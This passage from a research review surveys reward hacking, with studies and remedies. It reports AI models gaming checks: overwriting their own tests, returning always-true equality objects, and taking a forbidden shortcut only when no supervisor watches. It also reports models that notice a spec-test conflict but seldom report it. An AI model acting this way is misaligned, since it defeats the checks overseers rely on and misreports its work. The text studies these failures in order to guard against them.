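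Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games. They also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a model that lowers the agent's estimate of an action's value if it predicts that the action is harmful. The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other columns use a scale on which an agent that chooses at random scores 100.

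| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |

The penalty removed about 90% of the extra violations and lowered the score by only 2 points, so most of the misconduct added little to it. However, the result was still slightly worse than choosing at random, which is a low standard. The benchmark also adds up violations over a whole game, so agents that play longer have more opportunities to commit them.

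Mujtaba and colleagues then took the agent trained for points and, without retraining it, adjusted its choices during play to avoid one kind of harm at a time. When the agent and the adjustment had equal influence, total violations fell to 100, but the score fell to 15.6 points. Killing and physical harm tended to fall when deception and spying rose, probably because deception was often the alternative to violence in the games. A reward that penalises only killing could therefore train an agent to lie.

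### Language models in 2026

The experiments so far involve small networks or games, but language models trained on faulty rewards behave similarly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and kept a complete set out of training. The model's pass rate rose to 86% on the incomplete tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%.

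One exploit was to return an object whose equality check always returns true, so that it matched any correct answer. In an example from step 40, the model's written reasoning treated this as a valid solution. By step 140, the model acknowledged that the trick didn't solve the problem but submitted it because it would pass the tests. The researchers also questioned the model at different stages of training about what the tests check and how a wrong answer could pass. Better answers predicted more cheating later, even when the model gave them while cheating was still rare.

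Models can learn to cheat when their honest attempts rarely earn reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters overwrite the tests for their own code. For about the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed them. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any answer passed. The pattern appeared in all five training runs for each model.

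With easier problems, one of the two models stayed honest. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner. An ethical score that a model can rarely earn honestly may create a similar incentive to cheat.

Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four gridworlds. In Absent Supervisor, a short cut crosses a forbidden square, and the visible reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score always includes it. After training, the largest model had learned to take the short cut, with a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Penalising only detected violations can favour undetected ones.

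In another gridworld, a boat is meant to complete laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models moved back and forth over a single rewarded square, which earned about 22 on the visible reward and about 0 on the hidden score, compared with roughly 50 for proper laps. In a third gridworld, smaller models walked into water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Training reinforced this because ending the episode early meant fewer penalties for taking steps.

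Çağatan and Zhao correctly conclude that training widens the gap between the visible and hidden scores, but the untrained models had no gap because they did badly on both. In *Absent Supervisor*, training raised the largest model's hidden score well above its starting level. If the untrained model is the base policy, this result is a missed opportunity rather than reward hacking by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*.

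Current commercial models vary widely in how often they exploit a faulty test. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 did so in 86% of episodes, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. The three that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly reported it only 27% of the time.

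The instructions conflicted, because they told the model to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted only if every test passed. In a later run with seven models, the researchers added one sentence giving the specification priority, and none of the 280 episodes involved cheating. Unclear priorities therefore seem to have caused much of the cheating, though that doesn't excuse the failure to report the conflict. The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether models would still follow a clear instruction after training on a reward that favours cheating.

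### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The easiest precaution is to record each score as well as the total. The designer can then see when one term rises while another falls. This doesn't help when a score is measured wrongly or a term is missing, so the designer also needs measures that aren't part of the reward. Beigi and colleagues could see their model getting worse only because they had such a measure. None of these studies tested whether designers who see separate scores make better decisions.

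A held-out judge serves the same purpose for qualities such as respect. It should come from a different family than the training judge, because in the medical rubric experiment, a judge from the same family detected a much smaller decline than an unrelated one did. It also has to stay out of training, since otherwise it becomes another proxy.

Switching to a better reward may not undo what a model has learned. When Beigi and colleagues rewarded their model according to the complete tests, visible cheating declined, but the model could still describe how to exploit the incomplete ones. When the researchers went back to the incomplete tests, the model quickly started cheating again.

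Early stopping has indirect support. If Beigi and colleagues had stopped training near step 100, they would have kept a model that passed 49% of the complete tests instead of 12%. But the proxy does not show when to stop, so early stopping depends on a held-out score. A low rate of cheating is also an unreliable signal, because Wu and Tang's models cheated less between steps 10 and 25, just before they learned to cheat successfully.

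Many developers also limit how far a model can drift from its starting point. They train on

reward − β × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's answers and the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the limit. For a single choice, the best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

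Suppose the starting model cheats 1% of the time, and cheating earns 1 more point than honesty. With β = 0.5, the best policy cheats about 7% of the time. With β = 0.1, it cheats more than 99% of the time. The stronger limit (β = 0.5) reduces cheating, but it restricts rare good behaviour just as much. If the starting model gives a respectful answer 1% of the time and this earns 1 extra point, the stronger limit raises the rate to only about 7%.

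The evidence on drift is incomplete. Çağatan and Zhao's models still exploited the reward with a drift penalty of β = 0.01, but the study didn't test a stronger one. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors in their main comparison did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one, and guessing would score 50%. Distance from a trusted policy is a poor measure of harm because a policy can change a lot for good reasons.

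Çağatan and Zhao could not stop models from settling on a trick too early. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, a bonus for varied output, and crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes. A small bonus made no difference, and a large one produced incoherent text. However, their method compared only four attempts at a time, so it could easily miss rare good behaviour. If 1% of attempts completed a lap, only about 4% of groups would contain a completed lap.

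Other researchers look for signs of cheating inside the model. Wu and Tang identified a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts, and reduced the reward for answers that showed it. They report that this suppressed cheating more robustly than blocking the pattern while the model wrote its answers. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, intervened only while a finished model was in use, and only when a similar signal passed a threshold. They report that this significantly reduced cheating with little loss of ability. They avoid training against the signal because earlier work found that capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity. That objection also applies to Wu and Tang's method, although their models were small.

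Designers can also test a reward before training by editing sample answers, as the medical study did. For a composite ethical reward, they could take a good reply and add an insult and three courtesies. If the total rises, the reward scores the edited reply above the better original.

Designers can test a reward for hackability before training by checking whether it ranks a short list of sample episodes the way people do. Twenty episodes form 190 pairs, and people can rank the important pairs by hand. The list should include episodes in which the agent does nothing, breaks a rule several times or harms someone whom no score covers. A reward that passes may still be unsafe, because training will try far more than 20 policies, but a flaw is much easier to fix before training than after it.
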